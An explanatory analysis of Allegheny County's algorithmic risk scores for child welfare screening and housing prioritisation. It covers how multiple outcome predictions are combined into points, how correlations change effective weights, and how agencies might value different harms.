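The first version, launched in 2016, predicted re-referral, meaning another report about the same child, and placement in foster care within two years. The developers later dropped re-referral and kept placement. Re-referral depends on whether someone, such as a neighbour or teacher, makes a report, and people sometimes do so out of a grudge. Foster placement is a more serious event, but it depends on what caseworkers and judges decide.

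People disagree about how much that matters. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, treats removal from home as an outcome that "implies high risk of maltreatment". The ACLU's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, objects that the tool predicts what the agency itself will do. A high score also makes an investigation more likely, which can lead to a removal that then counts as a correct prediction. An AUC cannot distinguish this effect from a real ability to find children in danger.

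The auditors also examined choices the developers made after choosing the target. In their own report, the developers called one threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". The model used records of whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, however long ago. Among reports from 2010 to 2014, 65% of households with a Black member had a jail record, compared with 40% of other households. When the auditors retrained the model without any of these "ever-in" variables, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737.

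How the county used the scores made a larger difference. The model scores each child from 1 to 20, but the county uses the highest score in the household. In the ACLU's example, a family has three children who score 5, 10 and 18. Even if the report is about the child who scores 5, the whole family counts as high-risk, and staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. Under this policy, 33% of households with a Black member would have been labelled high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size did not fully explain the difference, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

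## How are several predictions combined into one score?

Allegheny County predicts several events but fills each vacancy from one list, so it has to combine the predictions into one score for each household. It does this with points, and changing how it awards them can change who comes first even if the predictions stay the same.

### How the AHA turns risks into points

Software replaces the probability from each component model with a band from 1 to 20 that shows where the person ranks. On their 2019 poster, Kithulgoda and colleagues explained that the bands are equal in size, so band 20 holds the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk and band 1 holds the 5% with the lowest. Each band earns a set number of points:

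| Band | Position in the ranking | Points for each harm (both versions) | Points for homelessness (2026 score only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Top 5% | 5 | 15 |
| 18–19 | Next 10% | 4 | 12 |
| 15–17 | Next 15% | 3 | 9 |
| 10–14 | Next 25% | 2 | 6 |
| 5–9 | Next 25% | 1 | 3 |
| 1–4 | Bottom 20% | 0 | 0 |

The software adds up each person's points and sorts the totals into ten groups, which become the scores from 1 to 10. The version on the poster counted points for four harms, with a maximum total of 20. The version that went live in 2020 counted points for three, with a maximum of 15.

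For example, a man whose predicted risk of a jail booking is higher than that of 88% of people is in band 18 and gets 4 points. If he also ranks above 52% of people for frequent emergency visits (band 11, 2 points) and above 12% for a psychiatric stay (band 3, no points), his 2020 total is 6. The average total is about 5.5, so he is near the middle of the list despite his high risk of jail.

The points rise faster near the top of the ranking, where each point value covers a narrower range, but they stop rising at the top 5%. The person with the highest risk of jail in the county gets the same 5 points as someone at the bottom of band 20.

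The points also depend only on a person's rank, not on how likely the event is. People in the top tenth for frequent emergency visits earn 4 or 5 points, as do people in the top tenth for a psychiatric stay. When the county tested its 2026 models, 72% of the first group went on to have frequent emergency visits, while 48% of the second went on to have a psychiatric stay.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics describes the ten final groups as equal in size, but the precision and recall it published for the 2020 score imply that only 115 of the 1,726 test assessments (6.7%) scored 10. The groups are probably unequal because there are only 16 possible totals, from 0 to 15, and everyone with the same total has to go into the same group.

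The county's 2023 score for supervised mental health housing used the same points for two outcomes but skipped the final sorting. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, someone in band 17 for psychiatric stays and band 20 for emergency visits gets a final score of 3 + 5 = 8. A score of 10 therefore required being in the top band of both models, whereas a 10 on the AHA requires only that the total be among the highest. The county also set a minimum mental health total for joining the waiting list. It found that 863 past applicants for one group of homes had scored 6 or more, compared with the 862 people who had been able to move into those homes over the same period.

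### Triple points for homelessness

The 2026 score keeps the points for the three harms and adds a homelessness model worth three times as many points as each harm, because the county believes housing prevents future homelessness. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published only two of the new point values, 15 for band 20 and 3 for bands 5 to 9, but it used the same procedure as before, so the values in between should be 12, 9 and 6. Homelessness accounts for up to 15 of the 30 possible points and each harm for up to 5, so their nominal weights are one half and one sixth.

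Two invented applicants show the effect:

| | Psychiatric stay | Jail booking | Emergency visits | Homelessness | 2020 total | 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Band 20 | Band 20 | Band 20 | Below band 5 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 15 + 0 = 15 |
| Person B | Band 10 | Band 10 | Band 10 | Band 20 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 15 = 21 |

Person A outscores person B by 15 to 6 under the 2020 formula, but B outscores A by 21 to 15 under the 2026 formula. A's 15 was the highest possible total under the old formula. Under the new one, A only ties with someone who is in the top 5% for homelessness and the bottom fifth for all three harms.

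Small differences in homelessness risk can now outweigh large differences in the other risks. Someone who moves from band 17 to band 18 for homelessness gains 3 points. A person in the bottom fifth for jail risk would have to rise above 70% of people to gain 3 points from the jail model.

Some people on the list may still be scored under the old formula. When the county has too little data on someone, staff interview them, three separate models use the answers to make predictions, and the software turns the results into points in the usual way. In January 2026 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described these models as predicting the three original harms, and called the resulting score comparable to the AHA. The comparison was reasonable in 2020, but if the county has not added homelessness to the interview score, a newcomer with person B's risks gets no points for that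 risk, which now matters most.

Under the 2020 rules, when a family had one adult in the records and one newcomer, staff calculated both the AHA score and the interview score and used the higher one.

### What a single list costs in accuracy

A combined score usually predicts each event less well than the model built for that event. The county's tests of the 2026 score show by how much:

| Outcome | AUC of its own model | AUC of the combined score | Precision in the top tenth of its own model | Precision among people scoring 10 |
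|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric stay | 0.79 | 0.71 | 48% | 29% |
| Frequent emergency visits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 72% | 46% |
| Jail booking | 0.83 | 0.72 | 58% | 39% |
| Any homelessness | 0.71 | 0.68 | 65% | 58% |

Combining the predictions lowers the AUC least for homelessness, which has half the weight. With the earlier 2020 score, the AUC fell most for jail bookings, from 0.80 for the jail model to 0.71 for the combined score. For psychiatric stays it barely fell, from 0.84 to 0.83.

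In return, the county gets one list that covers all four kinds of event. People who scored 10 in the 2026 tests had an average of about 1.7 of the four in the following year, compared with about 0.8 for everyone assessed.

It is less clear how much this improves on ranking people with just one model, because each model also predicts the other events to some extent. The jail model, for example, has an AUC of 0.65 for frequent emergency visits and 0.63 for homelessness. Averaging the four AUCs using the county's weights gives 0.69 for the combined score, 0.67 for the jail model and 0.64 for the homelessness model. The gain from combining is modest on this measure, though it may be larger near the top of the list.

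### Other ways to combine predictions

Adding up points is only one way to combine predictions. Suppose three models each estimate a person's chance of a different event, and call these probabilities p1, p2 and p3. Person C has a 0.6 chance of one event and no chance of the other two. Person D has a 0.25 chance of each.

| Rule | Formula | Person C | Person D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one event | 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
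| Expected number of events | p1 + p2 + p3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Highest single risk | The largest of p1, p2 and p3 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Summed standardised scores | w1z1 + w2z2 + w3z3 | Depends on everyone else's risks | Depends on everyone else's risks |

C ranks first by the chance of at least one event, and D ranks first by the expected number of events. Both rankings are correct, because C is slightly more likely to have something go wrong, but people like D will have more things go wrong on average. In the earlier example of Dana, who had a high risk of jail, and Luis, who had heart failure, Luis ranks narrowly first by the chance of at least one event (63% to 62%), while Dana ranks first by the expected number (0.78 to 0.74).

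The formula for at least one event assumes that the events are independent, meaning that having one does not change the chance of having another. D's chance of at least one event would be 0.25 if the three events always happened together, and 0.75 if no two ever happened to the same person. An agency can avoid the assumption by training a single model to predict whether someone will have at least one of the events. The expected number of events does not depend on the assumption and is 0.75 in every case.

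Adding probabilities treats every event as equally bad unless the agency multiplies each probability by a weight. It also gives rare events very little influence. If nobody's chance of dying is above 3%, the risk of death can add at most 0.03 to a total in which the risk of jail might add 0.6.

Using the highest single risk as the score is useful when one serious danger is enough to justify help, because low risks elsewhere don't lower the score. But it ignores all the other risks, so someone with a 60% chance of each of the three events ties with C.

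Standardised scores put common and rare events on the same scale. In the formula, z is how far a person is from the average for one outcome, and w is the weight of that outcome. One way to calculate z is to take the person's rank and find the matching point on a normal distribution (a bell curve). Someone in the middle of the ranking gets 0, someone above 84% of people gets about 1, and someone above 99.9% gets about 3.1. Scores below the middle are negative by the same amounts, so someone above only 16% of people gets about −1.

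Summing on the normal scale differs from adding AHA points at both ends of the ranking. The normal scale separates a person at the 95th percentile (1.6) from one at the 99.9th (3.1), whereas both get 5 points under the AHA. Very low risks also subtract heavily from the sum. A person at the 99.9th percentile for jail and the 0.1st for homelessness has a sum of zero, the same as someone in the middle of both rankings. If both outcomes earned ordinary AHA points, the person with one very high risk would have 5 points and the person in the middle would have 4. Summing on the normal scale therefore favours people whose risks are high on every outcome.

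An agency can defend any of these rules, and it cannot settle the choice by collecting better data. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) makes a similar point about the choice of outcome. If models that predict different outcomes are similarly helpful for deciding who gets a service, the agency has some freedom to choose among them, as long as it stays within the number of places. The paper also uses partly synthetic data to explore whether that freedom could make allocation fairer.

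### Why the county rejected "at least one event"

The AHA's designers considered training one model to predict whether a person would have at least one of the three harms. The Centre for Social Data Analytics decided against it because the most common harm would dominate. Frequent emergency visits affected 21% of the people assessed, compared with 16% for each of the other two harms, so people at risk of those visits would tend to be ranked first.

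The arithmetic supports this. Suppose two people have average risks, except that the first has double the average chance of a psychiatric stay (32%) and the second has double the average chance of frequent emergency visits (42%). If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 55% for the first person and 59% for the second. The expected number of events is also higher for the second person, at 0.74 compared with 0.69. Under the AHA's points, the two would probably score about the same, because each has an unusually high risk of one outcome.

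But the second person is more likely to have a crisis, and an event is not less harmful because it is common. By giving equal points for equal ranks, the designers in effect counted each psychiatric stay or jail booking more heavily than each case of frequent emergency visits. That may be right, but it is a judgement about how harmful the events are, which base rates can't justify.

A better objection to predicting "at least one event" is that it treats a person who will have one crisis the same as a person who will have three. The county relied on this objection when it built its next combined score.

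### The Street Stabilization Team score

In July 2026 Allegheny County launched the Street Stabilization Team, a psychiatrist-led pilot for people on the street who have severe psychiatric symptoms and stay away from clinics. It has room for 20 to 30 people. Street medicine teams, crisis workers and others can refer people, and a model adds a list of 100 names each month, excluding people already in supportive housing or intensive treatment. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026) explains how the model works.

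The county trained four component models on 531,269 people who had used its services in the five years before June 2024. Each model predicts one event over the following year:

| Outcome | People who had it | Base rate | Precision in the 1,000 highest predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation | 2,509 | 0.47% | 34.7% |
| Jail booking | 5,870 | 1.10% | 62.3% |
| Shelter stay or street outreach contact | 2,515 | 0.47% | 70.1% |
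| Fatal overdose | 338 | 0.06% | 3.3% |

The AUCs range from 0.88 to 0.95, far above those of the 2026 AHA models, probably because the task is easier. Most of the half million people had little risk of any of these events, whereas everyone assessed with the AHA is already homeless.

Unlike the AHA's designers, the county chose to predict deaths here. Neither staff nor clients see the score, so staff do not have to explain it. The county uses fatal overdoses to identify people with a substance use disorder, and these, unlike treatment records, cannot be mistaken for a good sign.

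To combine the four predictions, the software ranks people on each outcome and divides them into 1,999 equal groups. It converts each person's group into a value on the normal distribution, multiplies that value by the outcome's weight, and adds up the four results. Because there are so many groups, people who would fall in the same AHA band can get different scores.

The county gives overdose a reduced weight because the model had only 338 deaths to learn from. The county also found that the model tends to overestimate overdose risk. This would not matter much by itself, because the formula uses only ranks, and the ranks stay the same if every prediction is too high by the same proportion. The more serious problem is that a model trained on so few deaths may rank people partly by chance.

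Converting predictions to ranks makes that problem worse. A well-calibrated model that cannot tell people apart gives everyone nearly the same probability, so it hardly affects a sum of probabilities. After conversion to ranks, its predictions are spread as widely as those of an excellent model, and someone has to reduce its influence by hand. As a result, death, the worst of the four events, counts least here, for reasons unrelated to its severity. The county has deferred deciding whether to value the outcomes in money or years of healthy life.

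### How well the street score works

The county compared the score with a rule of thumb that staff could apply without a model. The rule selects eligible people who, in the past year, had a jail booking, contact with a shelter or outreach team, a medical claim related to substance use and another related to mental illness. The county applied both methods to its records for each month of 2024 and checked what happened over the next year.

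| Event in the next year | Chosen by the score | Chosen by the rule of thumb | All eligible homeless residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail booking | 65.2% | 46.4% | 16.4% |
| Shelter stay or outreach contact | 70.4% | 45.9% | 40.8% |
| Involuntary hospitalisation | 23.0% | 16.3% | 4.1% |
| Fatal overdose | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| At least one of the four | 89.8% | 70.0% | 48.4% |

The score led to 1,200 referrals. The county gives the number of referrals from the rule as both 1,885 and 1,185, but only 1,185 fits its other figures.

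The last column supports the county's decision not to predict "at least one event". It shows that 48.4% of eligible residents had at least one of the events, and about five in six of those residents had contact with a shelter or outreach team. A model trained to predict any event would mostly have predicted that contact.

The county preferred a combined score because it wanted to find people likely to have several of the events. The score does this well. Adding up the rates for each kind of event gives an average of 1.6 kinds per referral by the score, compared with 1.1 per referral by the rule and 0.6 per eligible resident. The county expects most people on its list to have more than one kind of event, which is plausible, but its figures for the top 100 are consistent with anywhere from 42 to 68 people having more than one. The share of the top 100 with at least one event is 89% in the full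 report and 91% on the county's web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *The Street Stabilization Team (SST)*.

The result for overdoses is much weaker than it looks because the county counted referrals, not people. It reports a 206% improvement over the rule, based on 31 referrals that were followed by a fatal overdose, compared with 10 under the rule. But the same person could appear on the list month after month, and the 1,200 referrals covered only 284 people. If those who died appeared about as often as everyone else, there were roughly seven deaths, compared with three under the rule.

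The test may also overstate how well the score performs in general. The models learned from events between June 2024 and June 2025, which overlap with the events in the test. If they learned from the outcomes of the people they were ranking, they would look more accurate than they are. The rule of thumb is also a weak baseline, because it only checks whether each kind of event happened and cannot rank someone with six jail bookings above someone with one.

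In a smaller check in October 2025, street nurses and crisis workers reviewed the 30 people with the highest scores to see whether they were right for the team. They knew 19 of them and thought 10 of those were a good fit. The other nine were already involved with services that the county's filter had failed to exclude, so combining the predictions differently would not have fixed the problem.

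## How much does each outcome really count?

An outcome's weight in a formula can differ from its influence on the ranking. In 2020 the AHA gave the same points for psychiatric stays, jail bookings and emergency visits, so each had a nominal weight of one third. But many people at high risk of a psychiatric stay are also at high risk of repeated emergency visits and get points for both, while someone whose only high risk is jail gets points once. The jail prediction therefore probably had less than a third of the influence on who came first.

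### How correlation changes the weights

Suppose an agency combines three standardised predictions into a total, T = w1z1 + w2z2 + w3z3, where each z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r12 be the correlation between z1 and z2, which is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Then:

- Covariance of z1 with T = w1 + w2r12 + w3r13
- Variance of T = the sum of each prediction's weight times its covariance with T
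- Correlation of z1 with T = covariance of z1 with T ÷ square root of the variance of T

As the first line shows, a prediction affects the total through its own weight, but it also moves with the total because of the weights on any predictions that correlate with it. The formulas suit the AHA's points well because all three harm models use the same bands and point values, so their points have the same spread.

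The county's methodology reports give AUCs but not correlations between predictions, so the example below uses invented correlations. All three weights are 1. The psychiatric and emergency predictions correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.2 with the jail prediction. The variance of the total is 1.8 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 5, and its square root is 2.24.

| Prediction | Nominal weight | Covariance with total | Correlation with total | Share of total's variance |
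|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric stay | 33% | 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Emergency visits | 33% | 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Jail booking | 33% | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 | 0.63 | 28% |

How far jail falls behind depends on the measure. The shares in the last column are effective weights, which the psychometricians Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that these shares can be negative. They use a measure that, when the relationships are linear, equals the square of each prediction's correlation with the total. This gives 0.65 for each health prediction and 0.39 for jail, so by this measure jail has about three fifths of the influence of either health prediction.

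Their example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the squared correlations with the total score are 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching.

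In the AHA example, jail would need a weight of 1.5, or 43% of the total weight, to have the same correlation with the total as the two health predictions do. Such a correction is not always possible. Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would give each part of five well-known indexes its declared importance. In four of the indexes, some weights would have had to be negative.

A component's influence on an index can differ greatly from its stated weight. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranks countries, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income, but all four components had roughly equal influence. Two parts of the Sustainable Society Index each had a weight of two sevenths. Holding one of them constant would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the index, and holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth, because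 some of the parts were negatively correlated.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) warns that combining highly correlated measures can count the same thing twice. But some correlation is unavoidable, and the extra influence isn't always a mistake. A person likely to have both a psychiatric stay and repeated emergency visits may well face two separate kinds of crisis. The case for a correction is stronger if the two records often describe one crisis, as when an emergency room visit leads to a psychiatric admission.

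### Half the weight can be more than half the influence

In the 2026 score, homelessness has a nominal weight of one half and each of the three harms has one sixth. Because the same band is worth three times as many points for homelessness as for a harm, the homelessness points have three times the standard deviation and nine times the variance. If the four predictions were uncorrelated, homelessness would account for 9/12, or 75%, of the variance in the total.

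Positive correlations bring that share down. If the three harms have the same correlations with each other as before, and homelessness has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them, its share is 61%. It would fall to 50% only if the three harm predictions were perfectly correlated, because they would then act as a single prediction with the same weight as homelessness. To give homelessness half of the influence, a county would have to give it less than half of the points.

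### What the models predict besides their own outcomes

The correlations in these examples are invented, but a cross-prediction table gives some idea of the real ones. It shows how well each model ranks people by the outcomes that the other models predict. This is the table that the Centre for Social Data Analytics published in 2020, with the combined score added. All figures are AUCs.

| 2020 model | Psychiatric stay | Emergency visits | Jail booking |
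|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric stay | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Emergency visits | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Jail booking | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Combined score | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The emergency model was trained only on emergency visits, but it predicted psychiatric stays almost as well as the psychiatric model did. This helps explain why the combined score, which took two thirds of its points from those two models, lost so little accuracy on psychiatric stays. The designers report the psychiatric model's AUC as 0.82 in one table and 0.84 in another, so the loss was either slight or zero. The emergency and psychiatric models were much less useful for predicting jail bookings, which helps explain why the AUC for jail bookings fell most.

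The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a similar table for the four models in the 2026 score. The last two rows compare the combined scores.

| Model or score | Any homelessness | Psychiatric stay | Emergency visits | Jail booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any homelessness | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Psychiatric stay | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Emergency visits | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
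| Jail booking | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 2026 combined score | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Previous combined score | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The homelessness model is close to chance at predicting psychiatric stays and emergency visits. Its points do little to identify people at risk of the health outcomes, and they reduce the influence of the models that do. The county takes the low figures as a sign that each model picks out different people, which is a good reason to include all four. This difference also makes the choice of weights matter more than it would if the models largely agreed.

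The last row shows the reverse of the 2020 pattern. The previous score still gave the three harms equal points, but in the newer data it ranked people best by jail bookings and worse by psychiatric stays. The most likely reason is that its psychiatric model had become less accurate. That model's predictions could still have strongly influenced the ranking, but they were less useful for identifying people who would have a psychiatric stay.

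A combined score's AUC for an outcome therefore depends on both how much the prediction of that outcome influences the score and how accurate that prediction is. Homelessness has at least half of the influence on the 2026 score, yet the score is better at ranking people by future jail bookings (AUC 0.72) than by future homelessness (AUC 0.68), because jail bookings are much easier to predict.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the county wants the score to do. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a formal test for scores that predict the wrong thing. The agency names one or more outcomes that the score may predict and one that it should not. The score passes if there is good statistical evidence that, after an adjustment for differences in base rates, its average error is larger for the forbidden outcome than for every permitted one.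 A score that fails may still be sound, since the test can miss a real difference.

The AHA is meant to predict jail bookings. But if the county had wanted a score that reflected the risk of homelessness more than the risk of jail, the previous score would almost certainly have failed, with AUCs of 0.54 for homelessness and 0.73 for jail. Even the 2026 score would probably fail. The AUCs are only a guide, because Coston compares errors instead.

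### How many people the combined score misses

Recall shows the drawback of a single list more clearly than the AUC does. The table compares the tenth of people ranked highest by each 2026 model with the people who score 10 on the combined score. A random tenth would include 10% of those who go on to have each event.

| Outcome | Recall of its own model's top tenth | Recall of people scoring 10 |
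|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric stay | 39% | 26% |
| Frequent emergency visits | 30% | 21% |
| Jail booking | 37% | 22% |
| Any homelessness | 20% | 16% |

Out of 1,000 people assessed, about 156 will have a jail booking within a year. The 100 people with the highest jail predictions include about 58 of them, while the people with a combined score of 10 include about 34.

Part of that gap comes from the size of the groups. The county's figures for jail and homelessness imply that only about 9% of people scored 10. If a full tenth had scored 10, the combined score's recall for jail could have been as high as 25%, still well below 37%.

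The county says that housing a tenth of the people assessed would let it intervene on over 20% of the harms it observed. That is true of the three original harms but not of homelessness, the outcome with the most weight. Recall for homelessness could not have been above about a third, because nearly 32% of people have that outcome and only a tenth would be housed.

### When equal weights are good enough

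Psychologists have long argued that exact weights matter less than people think. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes cases in which an equally weighted sum of a few measures predicted an outcome, such as graduate students' grades, better than experts did. Equal weights sometimes also beat weights fitted statistically to past data, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in small samples. Wainer gave a mathematical argument for the same conclusion in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976).

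The argument for equal weights holds only if the measures are on a common scale and a higher value on each points towards the outcome. None should be nearly useless, since equal weights would then count noise as much as information. It also helps if the measures are positively correlated, because different weights then produce similar totals.

The AHA's points meet the conditions on scale and direction. But the homelessness model has little in common with the two health models, so changing its weight can change the ranking a lot.

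A more basic difficulty is that Dawes and Wainer were writing about predicting a single recorded outcome. An agency with such a record can check whether equal weights predict the outcome as well as any others. Allegheny County has no record of need to check its weights against. If jail bookings, hospital stays and homelessness are signs of one underlying condition, equal weights are a sensible default. If they are separate harms, equal weights are a judgement that the harms matter equally, and neither Dawes nor Wainer offers any support for that.

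Statistically small differences between totals can also matter to applicants, because they can change who ranks highest. In the earlier example of three harms with invented correlations, doubling the weight on jail produces a total that has a correlation of 0.96 with the old one. Most researchers would regard the two as nearly the same measure. But if the predictions follow a normal distribution, almost one in five people in the top tenth would drop out of it. Adding homelessness with triple weight, and a correlation of 0.2 with each harm, would replace about half of the top tenth.

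### Counting the people whose place depends on the weights

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* sets out a way to measure this in real data. It builds on the older problem that many models can predict the same outcome almost equally well and still give different predictions for individuals. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing.

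Suppose there are k places. A person is "flippable" if the best model ranks them in the top k but some near-equal model does not, or the other way round. Top-k ambiguity is the share of people who are flippable. The paper also measures the share of people selected by the best model who could lose their place. Earlier measures did not fix the number of places, so two models could appear to disagree merely because one selected more people.

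The paper then applies the same idea to the choice of outcome. An index model (the paper's example is the AHA) is a weighted sum of predictions on a common scale. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people whose selection depends on the weights. The researchers identified these people with an optimisation program that searches for the weights that give each person their best and worst possible ranks.

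An agency could also combine the outcomes first, for example into a total harm score for each past client, and then train one model to predict that score. The two approaches give identical results with ordinary linear regression. They can differ with the kinds of model the AHA used, which were a form of logistic regression in 2020 and random forests (averages of many decision trees) in 2026.

The researchers tested their measure on a partly synthetic version of one hospital's patient records. The hospital wanted to choose patients for a programme of extra care, and the data included three outcomes a model could predict: total healthcare costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers trained a separate model for each and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

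For most measures of cost and illness, the share that the selected patients accounted for varied by less than five percentage points depending on which target the model predicted. But the proportion of Black patients among those selected varied by more than ten points. The researchers also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and arrived at 95% on chronic illnesses, 5% on total costs and nothing on avoidable costs.

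Changing the weights affected nearly 5% of patients, while switching between near-equal models for a single target affected only about 1% to 2%. The gap may be larger than it looks because, by the paper's formulas, the first figure is a share of all patients and the second is a share of those selected. In a programme with room for 3% of patients, 5% of all patients would be more people than there are places.

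When the researchers selected the top 10% of patients in the same experiment, more than half of those selected would have been chosen whatever the weights. The researchers call such people stable points, and an agency can defend selecting them without first agreeing on the weights.

The three hospital targets are closely related, since people with more illnesses tend to cost more. Jail bookings and homelessness are less closely related to emergency visits, so the AHA would probably have fewer stable points than the hospital did.

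### Later work on multiplicity

In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same hospital data to ask whether models that perform almost equally well reveal all the reasonable ways to share out places. They called patients "qualified" if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the coming year. They counted two selections as equally good if they included the same number of qualified patients. Even a small programme can have millions of equally good selections. For example, there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 who all qualify.

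The researchers ran 250 simulations with 1,000 patients each and built sets of near-equal models in four ways. Two models chosen at random from a set agreed on a patient about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two randomly chosen selections that were equally good. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model. Trying more models, or more weights on the same models, may therefore not help people whose records make them look low-risk on every outcome.

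That comparison sets a high standard, because Jain and colleagues identified the equally good selections by looking at who turned out to be qualified, which no agency knows when it has a place to fill. Their results show how much the models miss, but not how an agency could find the people they miss.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of near-equal models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that actual disagreement may be much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests. This is a reason to worry less about multi-target ambiguity, which is a worst-case measure. It counts a woman as ambiguous even if she loses her place only when jail has 99% of the weight, which nobody has proposed.

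Allegheny County could avoid that exaggeration by testing only weights that someone would seriously defend, such as 30% to 70% for homelessness. It already has the four predictions for each person, so it would only need to add up the points again with each set of weights. Staff could then see which households would reach the top of the list under every set, and limit case discussions to households whose place depends on the weights.

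## Who should set the weights, and how?

Testing a range of weights shows which households the choice affects, but someone still has to choose the weights. A weight is a claim about how bad one event is compared with another, which data can't show even when they show how likely each event is.

Of the invented applicants from earlier, Dana has a 45% chance of a jail booking and a 25% chance of a shelter stay next year, while Ruth's chances are 10% and 60%. If a shelter stay counts as one unit of harm and a jail booking as x units, Dana's expected harm is 0.45x + 0.25 and Ruth's is 0.10x + 0.60.

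| Exchange rate | Dana | Ruth | Who gets the apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A booking is twice as bad as a shelter stay (x = 2) | 1.15 | 0.80 | Dana |
| A booking is half as bad as a shelter stay (x = 0.5) | 0.48 | 0.65 | Ruth |

They tie when x is 1. Both rates in the table are defensible because bookings and shelter stays vary so much. Someone who is booked may be released the next morning or may lose a job, and a shelter stay can last one night or most of a year. Better records could separate the short stays from the long ones, but someone would still have to decide how many nights in a shelter are as bad as a month in jail.

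### The exchange rates inside the 2026 score

The 2026 score gives homelessness three times as many points as each of the three harms. But the points depend on people's ranks, so the exchange rate between the events themselves is not three to one. The test results published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services are enough to estimate that rate roughly.

People in the top tenth for jail risk get 4.5 points from the jail model on average, which is 2.65 more than the average person. Their risk of a booking is 42 percentage points higher than average (58% compared with 16%). People in the top tenth for homelessness get 7.95 points more than average, though their risk is only 33 percentage points higher (65% compared with 32%). Each percentage point of homelessness risk adds about 3.8 times as many points as a percentage point of jail risk. The same calculation gives 3.3 for psychiatric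 stays and 4.4 for frequent emergency visits.

In effect, the formula treats one person's further homelessness as about as bad as four people's jail bookings, and a single night in a shelter counts as homelessness. The ratio is higher than three to one because of the models' accuracy, not because of how bad homelessness is. The homelessness model is the least accurate of the four, so the people it ranks highest are not as far above the average risk.

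### Equal weights

An agency that hasn't agreed on which harm is worst can weight all the harms equally, as the AHA's designers did in 2020. Equal weights are easy to explain and hard to rig, and they often predict well when the harms are signs of one underlying condition.

Weights can be equal on one scale and unequal on another. The designers gave equal points for equal ranks, but by the same calculation as above, one jail booking carried the same weight in their score as about 1.3 psychiatric stays, or 1.4 cases of frequent emergency visits.

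The Allegheny County Department of Human Services faced a similar problem with the score for its Street Stabilization Team, the psychiatric outreach pilot. It standardised the predictions rather than simply adding up the probabilities, arguing that rare events such as death might be more severe than common ones. But rarity is a poor guide to severity. In the county's data, involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation is about as rare as contact with a shelter or outreach team, so rarity can't be used to tell which is worse.

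### Public cost

An agency can instead multiply each probability by what the event costs the public. If a booking costs $6,000 and a shelter stay costs $3,000, x is 2 and Dana gets the apartment. Santa Clara County's model has a similar effect, because it is designed to identify the people who will cost the most. Two of the model's developers, Toros and Flaming, argue that the savings from housing high-cost people could pay for help for low-cost people, according to a summary by Johnston and colleagues.

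Costs are easier to check than opinions, but they measure the burden on agencies. For example, a woman whose partner beats her in a tent costs the public nothing if she never calls anyone. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, quote a service provider who made a similar objection to a tool that predicts the same three harms as the 2020 score. All three are expensive, and the provider thought the tool was measuring "more financial cost to systems that have power" than "actual harms to actual people".

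### Money and years of healthy life

Economists have other scales that are meant to value harm to the person:

- The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.
- A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a score for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.
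- A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to illness and disability.

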